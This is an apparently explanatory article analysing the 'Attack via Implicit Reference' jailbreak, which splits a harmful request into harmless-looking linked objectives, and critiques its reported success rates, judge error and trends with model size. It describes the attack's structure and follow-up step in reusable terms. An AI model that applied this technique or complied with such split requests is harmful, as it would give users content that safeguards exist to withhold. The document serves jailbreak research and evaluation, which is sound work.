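# Attack via Implicit Reference (AIR): a jailbreak that splits a request into linked parts

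## What is the implicit reference attack, and why did models fail to refuse it?

Attack via Implicit Reference (AIR) is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker splits a harmful request into parts that each look acceptable and leaves the model to connect them through words such as "this". Wu, Mei and colleagues introduced the method in *You Know What I'm Saying* (October 2024). It succeeded on most of the harmful requests they tried against four prominent models of the time.

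### Refusal training

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, including text about harmful things. Developers then train it to follow some instructions and refuse others. The simplest refusal training pairs harmful requests with polite refusals until the model also refuses harmful requests outside the training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a training step on one harmful prompt also shifts the model's answers to similar prompts. Refusal spreads in the same way to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and in the early and middle phases of training the chance of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts. So developers cannot simply strengthen refusal until the model refuses every harmful request.

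Training of this kind depends heavily on how the user words the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI has since moved towards judging the safety of the answer, but o3 was trained in the older way. When Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a technical question that asked for the same information, it refused the one whose wording hinted at harm and answered the other in full.

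Anyone who wants to jailbreak such a model looks for a wording it will answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attempt in roughly those terms, as submitting a modified version of a forbidden prompt to get an answer to the original. Common modifications wrapped the request in a story or reworded it to avoid telltale phrases. Wu and colleagues argued that the newest models had learned to recognize both, but still missed harm that appears only when a reader puts two parts of a message together. The first half of that claim slightly overstates the models' ability. In Wu and colleagues' own comparison, putting requests into the past tense still got most of them past GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

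### How the parts join up

In AIR, a single request asks the model to carry out several writing tasks, called objectives. One objective names a subject and asks for something innocuous about it, such as an introduction. Another names an action but refers back to the subject without naming it. This is the implicit reference, a word or phrase whose meaning the model has to recover from earlier text. Harmless extra objectives, such as an abstract or a background paragraph, fill out the message, and the paper's standard version has four objectives in total. After the model replies, a second message asks for more detail, but neither message states the harmful request in one piece.

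An implicit reference gets its meaning from earlier text, as a harmless request shows. Suppose someone asks for a short article on sourdough bread, with a paragraph on its history and a last paragraph on how to make it at home. The instruction for the last paragraph does not name bread, so the model uses the earlier part of the request to work out what "it" means, and writes a sourdough recipe. If the user then asks for more detail in the last paragraph, the model has to identify that paragraph and its subject, partly from text it wrote itself.

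In the experiments, a separate language model split the requests. Newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often refused to do this, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also among the models on which the finished attack succeeded most often. This is plausibly because a model has to read the whole original request to split it, and refusal training prepares it for whole requests.

People often refer back in this way. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) notes that speakers leave context out because listeners can infer it. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter* (2019) found that in a sample of 2,000 conversations from Chinese social media, 33.5% of utterances referred back to something, 52.4% omitted something, and fewer than 30% did neither. The evidence for English is rougher. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems,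 reports backward references in more than 69% of English dialogues, but it counts pronouns, and many pronouns, such as "I" and "you", don't refer to anything said earlier.

People also rely on earlier context when they talk to language models. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that only 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats were self-contained. One user who had asked for citations, for example, later complained that the second one was not working. When the researchers deleted the conversation history and gave models only the latest message, the answers became substantially worse. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which also studied real conversations, found that 57% of user turns extended or built on the previous task, or about three quarters if opening requests are excluded. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) includes tasks whose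 subject is omitted or given only as a pronoun, because ordinary users write that way.

A developer therefore cannot fix AIR by training models to ignore backward references. The attack also requires no subtle inference, because the subject appears a few lines above the word that refers to it. In the terms used by Chen and colleagues, AIR needs only explicit context, such as the earlier conversation, and not implicit context, such as social norms, which appears nowhere in the text. It is odd that the model doesn't refuse, since it connected the parts of the request well enough to carry it out.

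### Why the refusal did not come

Wu and colleagues start from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that later training changes how a model behaves more than what it knows. On this view, refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that contain certain triggers but leaves its knowledge intact, so the model still answers harmful requests without those triggers.

The part about knowledge has decent support. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares models at successive stages of training on questions of cultural knowledge. Refusals of sensitive questions rose with alignment training, and so did an accuracy score for the questions that models still answered, from about 0.48 before such training to about 0.66 in the instruction-tuned versions. The paper calls this "gating rather than erasure", though refusing the hard questions could account for some of the rise in accuracy. *Beyond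 Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews findings that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and one that splits refusal itself into recognising a harmful request and acting on that recognition. That last split would fit AIR well, but it does not show which of the two steps the attack disrupts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously concludes that the evidence is compatible with the whole hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not establish that later training affects only style.

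Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why the model has something harmful to write. The model has the same knowledge when it refuses a direct request, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why splitting the request avoids triggering a refusal.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to refuse to competing objectives, Wei and colleagues' term for cases where a model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. They argue that each harmless task in AIR strengthens the model's tendency to complete the message, which outweighs its tendency to refuse. They tested this by raising the number of objectives from two to six. The attack's success rate rose from 91% to 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 64% to 83% on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with a slight dip on the way.

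GPT-4 rated how harmful each reply was, so fuller replies could have produced part of the rise that they read as a fall in refusals. More importantly, the attack already worked for 91% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two objectives, which is the bare split with no extra tasks. Extra tasks can have contributed little there, and competing objectives could explain the result only if the single harmless introduction supplied nearly all of the competition.

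Wei and colleagues might have classed the extra tasks under their other heading, mismatched generalization, which covers inputs that a model can handle but that its refusal training never reached. They list messages made of many random requests in a row there. This heading seems to fit AIR better. Models learn to resolve references from nearly all their training text, whereas refusal training, as Chen and colleagues describe it, mostly maps single prompts with explicit harmful cues to refusals. On this explanation, refusal training would not cover a request split in two, with or without an abstract and a background paragraph. But Wu and colleagues ran no experiment that would separate the two explanations, and both could be partly true.

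### The attention formula

Attention is the operation by which a language model, as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word), draws on earlier tokens, some heavily and others hardly at all. Wu and colleagues use it to put their account of the linking into a formula. For the objective that the attacker cares about (the target) and the objective that names the subject (the title), it reads:

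$$P_M(R) = P_M\left(O_{\text{target}} + \alpha(O_{\text{target}}, O_{\text{title}}) \cdot O_{\text{title}}\right)$$

Here P_M(R) is the probability that the model M produces the result R, and α is the attention weight between the two objectives. The general version does the same for a chain of n objectives, adding every earlier one to the last, each multiplied by its own weight:

$$P_M(R) = P_M\left(O_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \alpha(O_n, O_i) \cdot O_i\right)$$

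In the bread article, the title is sourdough and the target is the instruction to explain how to make it. When α is large, the title still influences the last paragraph. If α were zero, the model would have only the words "make it at home" to work from.

The formula is a fine picture of how references work but a very loose description of a language model. Every layer of a model contains many attention heads, small units that each compute their own attention weights between tokens. No single weight exists between two writing tasks, and the paper gives no rule for computing one from the many weights between tokens. It also doesn't define what it means to add one task to another. Because the paper reports no attention measurements from any model, the formula illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. The formula also has no term for refusal. It is the same for the bread article and a harmful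 request, so it cannot explain why a model answers where it should have refused.

Work on harmless sentences suggests what real evidence would involve. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave small models unfinished sentences about people such as Mary and her sister, where the next word could be "her" or "them". They then replaced the activity of individual attention heads with the activity produced by a near-identical sentence about Mary and her bike, and checked whether "them" became less likely. This identified heads that the choice of pronoun depends on, including one that links "her" to "Mary". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used a coarser test on a model that had to recall which box held a given object. Blocking attention from the final token to the object's name in layers 11 to 16 alone reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention between the referring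 word and the subject in an AIR message would show whether the harmful passage depends on that link. To explain why the model didn't refuse, researchers would also need to measure whether the combined meaning reaches the parts of the model that produce refusals.

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured attention during jailbreaks, but AIR was not among the three attacks it studied. The models' attention to the harmful request dropped as the attacks began to work. For one attack on Google's Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 of its level without any attack. This result cannot confirm or refute the formula, even though the formula requires strong attention to the earlier subject, because the study tracked attention to one passage that contained the whole harmful request, and an AIR message has no such passage.

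### Requests that cannot be split

The attack needs a subject that the model will discuss when it is named neutrally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused even a neutral introduction to paedophilia, for example, which left the attack without a harmless part. The AIR paper suggests that the same difficulty probably explains why the attack succeeded less often on sexual content in most models, and why the LLaMA and Qwen models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up better on requests involving physical harm.

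For physical harm I would not lean on that explanation, and the authors' own notes give a reason.

LLaMA-3-70B, Meta's larger model, did not refuse a weapons request, but it lacked the knowledge to write a sufficiently harmful answer. A low success rate in this category could therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as refusals. The 100 test requests cover ten categories of harm, so a few requests can change one category's success rate substantially.

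The attack can also fail at the second message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stressed in its first reply that the activity was illegal, then held back when the attacker asked for more detail. The warning was now part of the conversation, so it influenced the model's next reply, as did the subject the attacker had introduced.

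## How often did the attack succeed, and what do the figures measure?

In 2024 Wu and colleagues tried AIR on 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with ten requests in each of ten categories, such as malware, fraud and disinformation. They attacked four main models and allowed up to 20 attempts per request, each in a new conversation with a fresh rewording. A judge, which is a model or rule, classified each reply as a successful jailbreak or not, and the attack stopped at the first reply judged successful.

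The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt got that verdict. The first-attempt success rate counts only the first try.

The main judge, LLaMA-3-70B, was given JailbreakBench's instructions to label a reply unsafe only if it contained harmful content that answered the request in specific detail. In a second set of results, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as success. Wu and colleagues also recalculated both sets of results after discarding replies that contained a stock refusal phrase.

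| Attack and measure | LLaMA-3-70B | Qwen-2-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR, up to 20 attempts, Llama judge | 88% | 90% | 95% | 94% | 91.75% |
| The same, without replies containing refusal phrases | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 83.75% |
| AIR, first attempt, Llama judge | 42% | 49% | 58% | 59% | 52% |
| AIR, up to 20 attempts, GPT-4 judge | 84% | 81% | 95% | 93% | 88.25% |
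| Past Tense, up to 20 attempts, Llama judge | 65% | 69% | 83% | 27% | 61% |
| Past Tense, first attempt, Llama judge | 19% | 32% | 53% | 5% | 27.25% |
| DeepInception, one attempt, Llama judge | 9% | 1% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 judge | 14% | 19% | 18% | 2% | 13.25% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 90% on most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2-72B. In the table, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceed 90%. Qwen-2-72B reaches exactly 90% with Llama as the judge and 81% with GPT-4 as the judge. If replies containing refusal phrases are excluded, no model exceeds 90%. With 100 requests, chance can move a rate near 90% by about six points in either direction.

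The 83.75% is not simply a corrected version of the 91.75%, because discarding every reply with a refusal phrase may also discard harmful answers that open with an apology. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), adding one refusing sentence before a harmful reply made three small judge models change their verdict to harmless in 39% to 88% of cases.

### What twenty attempts do to a success rate

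Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a simple formula for retries. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A request that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attack can therefore have a high success rate after 20 attempts even if most attempts fail.

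AIR did better than that, succeeding on the first attempt for about half the requests. But the requests must have differed greatly in their chance of success. If every request had had a 52% chance per attempt, about 95% would have succeeded within four attempts and practically all within 20. Instead, about 8% still failed after 20 attempts. Some of these were probably requests whose subject the model would not discuss even neutrally.

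A determined attacker can retry, so the 20-attempt rate is closer to what they could achieve, provided that the model's operator doesn't notice and the attacker can recognise a good answer. The first-attempt rate better measures how often refusal training fails on this kind of request.

The experiment lacks a comparison with plain requests repeated 20 times. Wu and colleagues also asked the models directly, apparently only once, and at most one request in 100 succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each. None succeeded when tried once. At least one of the 100 tries succeeded for 50% of the requests according to a model judge, and for about 42% according to an informal manual check. The models that AIR attacked are much stronger, so their rates could be quite different, but the comparison would have been easy to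 run.

### Judge error

Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. LLaMA-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, wrongly flagging 11.6% of the harmless replies and missing 5.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did about as well, wrongly flagging 10.0% and missing 9.1%. A rule that looks only for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless replies, too many for it to serve as a judge on its own.

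An error rate of 12% sounds tolerable, but retries magnify it, because the attack stops at the first reply the judge flags. Suppose an attack never really works, the judge wrongly flags 12% of its harmless replies, and the errors are independent of each other. Over 20 attempts the chance of a false success is:

$$1-0.88^{20}\approx 0.92$$

A worthless attack would then score 92%, which is almost exactly AIR's average.

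Errors clearly did not accumulate like this on refusals. Past Tense was scored by the same judge and also had 20 attempts, but it reached only 27% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if all 27 successes were mistakes, the formula implies that the judge wrongly flagged only about 1.6% of replies. Most of Claude's replies to Past Tense were presumably refusals, and a plain refusal is easy to recognise.

AIR's replies are harder to judge because they are long and look compliant, and the judge has to decide whether a passage contains real harmful detail or only mentions the subject. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested JailbreakBench's judging instructions on 330 replies that remained after refusals were removed. Mu used a newer Qwen model instead of LLaMA-3-70B, so the results apply only roughly to the LLaMA judge. Human labelers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes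 that the Qwen judge reported. Mu's figures also imply that it flagged about 30 of the 257 unsuccessful replies (12%) as successes.

So the error rate in the worked example is realistic for replies that look compliant. The assumption of independence is weaker, because a judge probably misreads replies to some requests often and replies to others rarely. In that case, fewer requests become false successes than the formula predicts.

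These problems affect the first-attempt rate much less. If the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured also hold for replies to AIR prompts, a measured 52% corresponds to a true rate of about 49%, so judge error alone cannot account for the attack's measured success.

Wrong flags could explain a good part of the climb from 52% to 92%. In the extreme case, where every later reply looks compliant but is harmless, they would be enough to produce all of it. Many of the later attempts presumably did succeed. The published rates cannot show how many, but a human check of the final replies would.

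Chao and colleagues do not let attacks submitted to JailbreakBench use its LLaMA-3-70B judge, because an attack can end up fitted to the judge's mistakes. AIR used this judge to decide when to stop and then counted the same verdict as the result. The rule does not cover papers that report their own experiments, and AIR did not use the judge to guide its rewording. But picking the first flagged reply out of 20 still selects for the judge's mistakes.

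*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance about the results with GPT-4 as judge. For that study, five graduate students reviewed replies to five other attacks on four models. One widely used GPT-4 judging method overstated success by 27 percentage points on average. The 1-to-10 rating method that Wu and colleagues borrowed from PAIR came much closer, with an average success rate of 14.6% against the reviewers' 11.1%. But its errors ranged from 7.5 points too low to 13.5 points too high. The largest overestimate was for ReNeLLM, which, somewhat like AIR, surrounds the request with other material.

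Judges also miss real harm. On 596 replies with human labels, Gao found that three small judge models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The small judges were far smaller than those used for AIR, and Gao had not tuned their instructions. Still, a different judge could have lowered or raised AIR's rates. On Qwen-2-72B, switching from one judge to the other changed the rate by nine points.

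### Was the comparison with other attacks fair?

Wu and colleagues compared AIR with three earlier attacks. DeepInception hides the request in a fictional story, Past Tense rewords it as a question about the past, and PAIR has another model revise it repeatedly. AIR succeeded more often than all three on every model in the table, but the attacks were not tested under equal conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack works best rest on similarly unequal comparisons.

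GPT-4o reworded the requests for AIR, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for Past Tense and PAIR. The number of tries also differed: AIR and Past Tense had up to 20 attempts, PAIR had five searches of five rounds each, and DeepInception had one attempt. Each AIR attempt takes two messages to the target model, so 20 attempts can take 40 messages.

The single attempt matters most for DeepInception. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DeepInception's prompt on one small model five times instead of once, the success rate rose from 32% to 66%. A fairer comparison is between DeepInception's 10% and AIR's 52% on the first attempt, which is still a wide gap.

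PAIR's figures look the least reliable. Wu and colleagues measured 18% for PAIR on GPT-4o, whereas Chao and colleagues had measured 34% on the older GPT-4, with a different helper model and a larger budget. The two results don't contradict each other, because the targets differ, but the settings Wu and colleagues used could easily explain part of PAIR's low success rate.

Past Tense is the most informative comparison because it had the same judge and the same number of attempts. The weaker rewording model does not seem to have lowered its success rate much. Wu and colleagues measured 83%, and Past Tense's original paper reported 88% on GPT-4o with the same benchmark, according to *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

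On GPT-4o, AIR succeeded on the first attempt for 58% of requests, compared with 53% for past-tense rewording, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 59% and 5%. Poor rewording is unlikely to explain that gap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's past-tense versions worked more than half the time on GPT-4o. Claude had evidently learned to refuse harmful questions about the past, but this did not help it refuse requests split into parts.

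### Extra tasks and a second model

The success rate also rose when Wu and colleagues added harmless tasks to the first message. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose about one point per task, which is small enough to be chance, though the rate started at 91% and had little room to grow. The 19-point rise on LLaMA-3-8B is probably a real effect. The first extra task added 14 of those points, and the next three together added five.

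These rates also count successes on retries, which hides differences between versions of an attack that all work eventually. First-attempt success rates for each number of objectives would be a more sensitive test of whether extra tasks weaken refusal.

Adding a second model to the conversation raised the success rate by four percentage points on each of two small models, which is within sampling error.

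### Independent tests

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the original papers for the attacks it included.

In the one independent replication found, by Fang and colleagues, AIR succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with the 95% that Wu and colleagues had reported. Fang and colleagues had language-model agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs, using the original code where it existed. They ran each one under conditions close to those of its paper, which for AIR meant GPT-4o, JailbreakBench's requests and the Llama judge.

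That result is a little less independent than it sounds. The agents' first version of AIR scored more than ten points below the published rate, which triggered a round of repairs. The system makes such repairs only when an attack underperforms, so its errors tend to inflate the success rate. The replication also used the same judge, so it shares that judge's errors.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using a different set of requests, AdvBench, and GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, AIR succeeded on 78% of requests. The 30 attacks averaged 29.5% on that model, and six failed completely. So AIR still worked after a year of further safety work that had blocked many other jailbreaks.

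Both the requests and the judge had changed, so the 78% does not show that GPT-5.1 resists AIR better than GPT-4o did. Attacks may also succeed more easily on AdvBench requests. In Chao and colleagues' results, PAIR succeeded against one model on 83% of the requests taken from AdvBench, but on only 58% of those written for JailbreakBench.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI also released in 2025, resisted far better. Fang and colleagues group AIR with two other attacks, and the three averaged a 2.1% success rate on this model, so AIR succeeded on at most about 6% of requests. They suggest that commercial assistants are vulnerable to attacks written as structured requests because developers train them to handle such requests reliably, whereas OpenAI may have tuned GPT-OSS-120B to refuse more readily. They did not test this explanation.

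None of the ten models dates from 2026, and there seems to be no published test of AIR on a model that does.

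## Are larger models more vulnerable?

Wu and colleagues found that AIR succeeded more often on the larger models in all three model families they tested. One might hope for the opposite, since larger models generally understand requests better and so might notice when two parts of a message add up to something harmful. The paper calls this pattern reverse scaling, but the more common term for larger models doing worse on some measure is inverse scaling. However, the data show convincingly only that the attack works poorly on very small models.

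### The results by family

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, counted in billions (B). For the success rates below, GPT-4 judged the replies, and the attack had up to 20 attempts per request. The last column gives the share of requests whose reply contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Family | Model | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
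| Qwen-2 | 0.5B | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen-2 | 1.5B | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen-2 | 7B | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen-2 | 72B | 81% | 87% |
| LLaMA-3 | 8B | 77% | 81% |
| LLaMA-3 | 70B | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | mini | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | full | 95% | 92% |

With 100 requests per model, several of these differences are too small to trust. The rate for LLaMA-3 rises by 7 points from 8B to 70B, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points if the samples are treated as independent. The rates for the two largest Qwen-2 models differ by one point, although one model is ten times as large as the other. The 8-point rise from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o is about equal to its margin of error. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so Wu and colleagues classed them as medium and large based on indirect information.

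Larger models may still be slightly more vulnerable. The average rise across those three pairs is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Every model was tested on the same 100 underlying requests, so comparing results request by request could be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

At the lower end of the Qwen-2 family, however, the attack's success rate rose by 32 points from 0.5B to 1.5B, far more than chance would produce, and by another 13 points from 1.5B to 7B, just outside the margin of error. The 0.5B model's low rate is not evidence that it is safe, because the model tended to write text unrelated to the request, which the judge had no reason to call harmful.

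### Refusal and ability

Wu and colleagues explain the trend by saying that larger models refuse about as often as smaller ones but are better at carrying out the linked objectives. This treats the success rate as the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{not refused}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not refused})$$

If a model answers 90 out of 100 requests, but only a third of its answers contain real harmful detail, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. A more capable model that refuses just as often could raise the success rate to 90% by giving such detail in every answer.

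The Qwen-2 results fit this explanation, since the success rate more than doubled while the share of replies without a refusal phrase stayed between 87% and 93%. The LLaMA-3 results do not fit it. Both measures rose by 7 points, so at face value the larger model's extra successes came from refusing less often. But that rise is within sampling error, so it is weak evidence against the explanation.

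GPT-4o's success rate (95%) is higher than its non-refusal rate (92%), so some replies must have contained both a refusal phrase and enough harmful detail for a top score. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 103%, which can't be the share of non-refusing replies that were harmful. To separate refusal from ability, we would need the share of all replies that were harmful and contained no refusal phrase, which Wu and colleagues published only for their four main models.

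For the smaller models, the totals give only a range for how many replies were both harmful and free of refusal phrases. If 80 of 100 replies from Qwen-2-7B were harmful and 93 had no refusal phrase, between 73 and 80 were both. The other ranges below are calculated the same way. All the ranges assume that the two totals describe the same replies.

| Model | Harmful, with no refusal phrase | Harmful share of unrefused replies |
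|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 22–35% | 25–40% |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 59–67% | 64–73% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 73–80% | 78–86% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 69% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 58–77% | 72–95% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79–87% | 86–95% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 95% |

In the Qwen-2 family, ability clearly improved up to 7B and then apparently levelled off. On this stricter count, the attack did slightly worse on the 72B model than on the 7B, although the gap could be as small as four points. For LLaMA-3, the share of unrefused replies that were harmful could have changed by anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 20-point rise, which is too wide a range to be useful.

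Retries also make the non-refusal rate harder to interpret, because it probably describes only the final reply in each attack. A model that refused 19 times and then answered would count as not refusing, so two models could have the same rate even if one refused far more often.

### Later studies

Most later work on other attacks finds either that larger models are safer or that size has no consistent effect. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) put 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the templates' success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5B parameters to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 53.8% at 3B and 17.4% at 70B.

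The smallest Qwen model was the easiest target in Pal's study, while its predecessor was the hardest in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The difference between the attacks probably explains much of the discrepancy. A template leaves the harmful request in one piece, so a weak model can answer it without linking separate parts.

The larger models in Pal's study were also safer without a template. Plain requests succeeded 11.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 1.8% on the largest. The templates multiplied the odds of success by roughly 6 to 18, depending on the model. This effect did not differ reliably between small and large models once Pal allowed for possible judge error.

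Pal acknowledges that other factors varied along with size. Models under 8B ran locally in a compressed 4-bit form, while the larger ones ran on commercial services that may add their own filters. Text-generation settings also differed, and the Llama models came from two generations. The judge agreed least with a human reviewer on the models with the highest attack success rates.

As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success. The rates for the three Qwen2.5 models then became 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%. The drop from 0.5B to 7B almost disappeared. The remaining drop was between a compressed local model and a hosted one, where the effect of size is hardest to separate from that of other differences.

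Chance differences between training runs also complicate nearly all comparisons of size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models with 1B parameters the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse a jailbreak. Pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation between the models. The rest came from differences between training runs on the same data, including the random order of examples in safety training. In a study with one model per size, such as Wu and colleagues' or Pal's, a lucky training run can therefore look like an effect of size.

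Safety training seems to make size a more reliable defence against attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) first attacked models trained on a simple classification task, without safety training. Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often on a model with 6.7B parameters than on one about 50 times smaller.

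The robustness of the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, increased steadily with size from 0.5B to 14B. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. In their training experiments on classifiers, larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same robustness.

Yet Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no steady trend with model size in *JailBound*, where they optimized attacks separately for each open model. Success peaked at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma, Google's open family. The 14B Qwen2.5 model was the most vulnerable of its family in *JailBound*, although it was the most robust in the other study. The attack prompts in *JailBound* came from a fine-tuned version of a 14B Qwen2.5 model, which might have made them especially effective against the related 14B target. The researchers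 suggest that a model's capacity affects how well it understands a complex attack, but they did not test this.

### The attacker's ability

A target's size may matter less than how capable it is relative to the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one tried to jailbreak the other. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

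Four early Llama models, however, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually intensive safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

In the AIR experiments, GPT-4o reworded the requests for every target, so its advantage in capability was greatest over the smallest models. If AIR followed the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found, those models should have been the easiest to jailbreak, but they were the hardest. The comparison is only approximate, though, because GPT-4o only split the request and didn't adapt to the target's replies. The attacker still has to be capable enough to split the request, which GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled to do.

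### Can both trends be true?

A larger model could be more vulnerable because it is better at following an attack that requires inference, or less vulnerable because it benefits more from safety training. Which effect is stronger would depend on the attack and on how the developer trained the model. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) likewise found larger models more vulnerable to their attack and attributed this to the models' better instruction-following.

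This explains the results for the smaller Qwen-2 models well, but it gives less support to the claim that the largest models are the most vulnerable. AIR requires only an easy inference, so ability beyond a modest level should add little to a model's vulnerability, and we would expect the levelling-off seen at 7B.

Other results are harder to explain. *SoK* (2025) reports that the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string to a request, rose from 33% at 1.5B parameters to 55% at 32B, even though the model doesn't have to infer anything from the string. According to Pal, these models were distilled from DeepSeek, meaning they were trained on a larger model's outputs. *SoK* points to limited safety training in many open DeepSeek models. That could explain why size did not help, but not why the larger models were more vulnerable.

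Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, also found that unsafe results rose with model size. They generated new adversarial prompts from records of real AI incidents, and the share of unsafe results in Google's Gemma-3 family went from 6.2% at 1B to 14.5% at 27B. The difference was barely visible on an older set of tests because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Perhaps the smaller models produced fewer unsafe results because they understood the new prompts less well, but Deniz and colleagues did not separate refusal from ability either.

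The two-effects explanation is therefore plausible, but it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to rate how much inference each attack requires before measuring how the attack's success changes with model size.

Attack success rates often differ more between developers and training methods than they did between model sizes in the AIR results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a 7B Mistral model and 30.8% of the time on a 3B Llama model. Across all seven models in that study, larger ones tended to be safer, but the trend was not statistically significant. Fang and colleagues' replication also found a large gap for AIR itself, whose success rates on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two OpenAI models from the same year, differed by more than 70 points.

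A larger model can perform worse even when its only job is to screen harmful text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Meta's LlamaGuard scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion.

### What a controlled test would need

A proper test of whether larger models are more vulnerable to AIR would use models that differ only in size, with the same data and safety training and several training runs at each size. Every model would run with the same settings and receive the same split requests, whereas in the original experiment different models saw different rewordings. Researchers would need about 500 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the 7 points in LLaMA-3, or perhaps fewer if they compared results request by request.

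They would also need to measure ability separately, for example by giving each model harmless requests split in the same way, such as the article on sourdough bread. If a model cannot work out that the last paragraph should be about bread, its failure to carry out a harmful request is not evidence of safety.

In their chat-model test, Howe and colleagues guard against the opposite mistake by scoring only requests that the model refused before the attack, because a model that answers harmful requests without the attack has not been jailbroken. A study of AIR should take both precautions, then record for every first attempt whether the model refused and whether a human reviewer found the reply harmful.

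Even then, the answer would depend on what "the same safety training" means. If larger models learn more from each example, giving every model the same examples favours the larger ones. Training the models until they all refuse plain harmful requests equally often would remove much of that advantage and test more directly whether size makes a model worse at recognising a harmful request split into parts.

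## Which defences address the attack?

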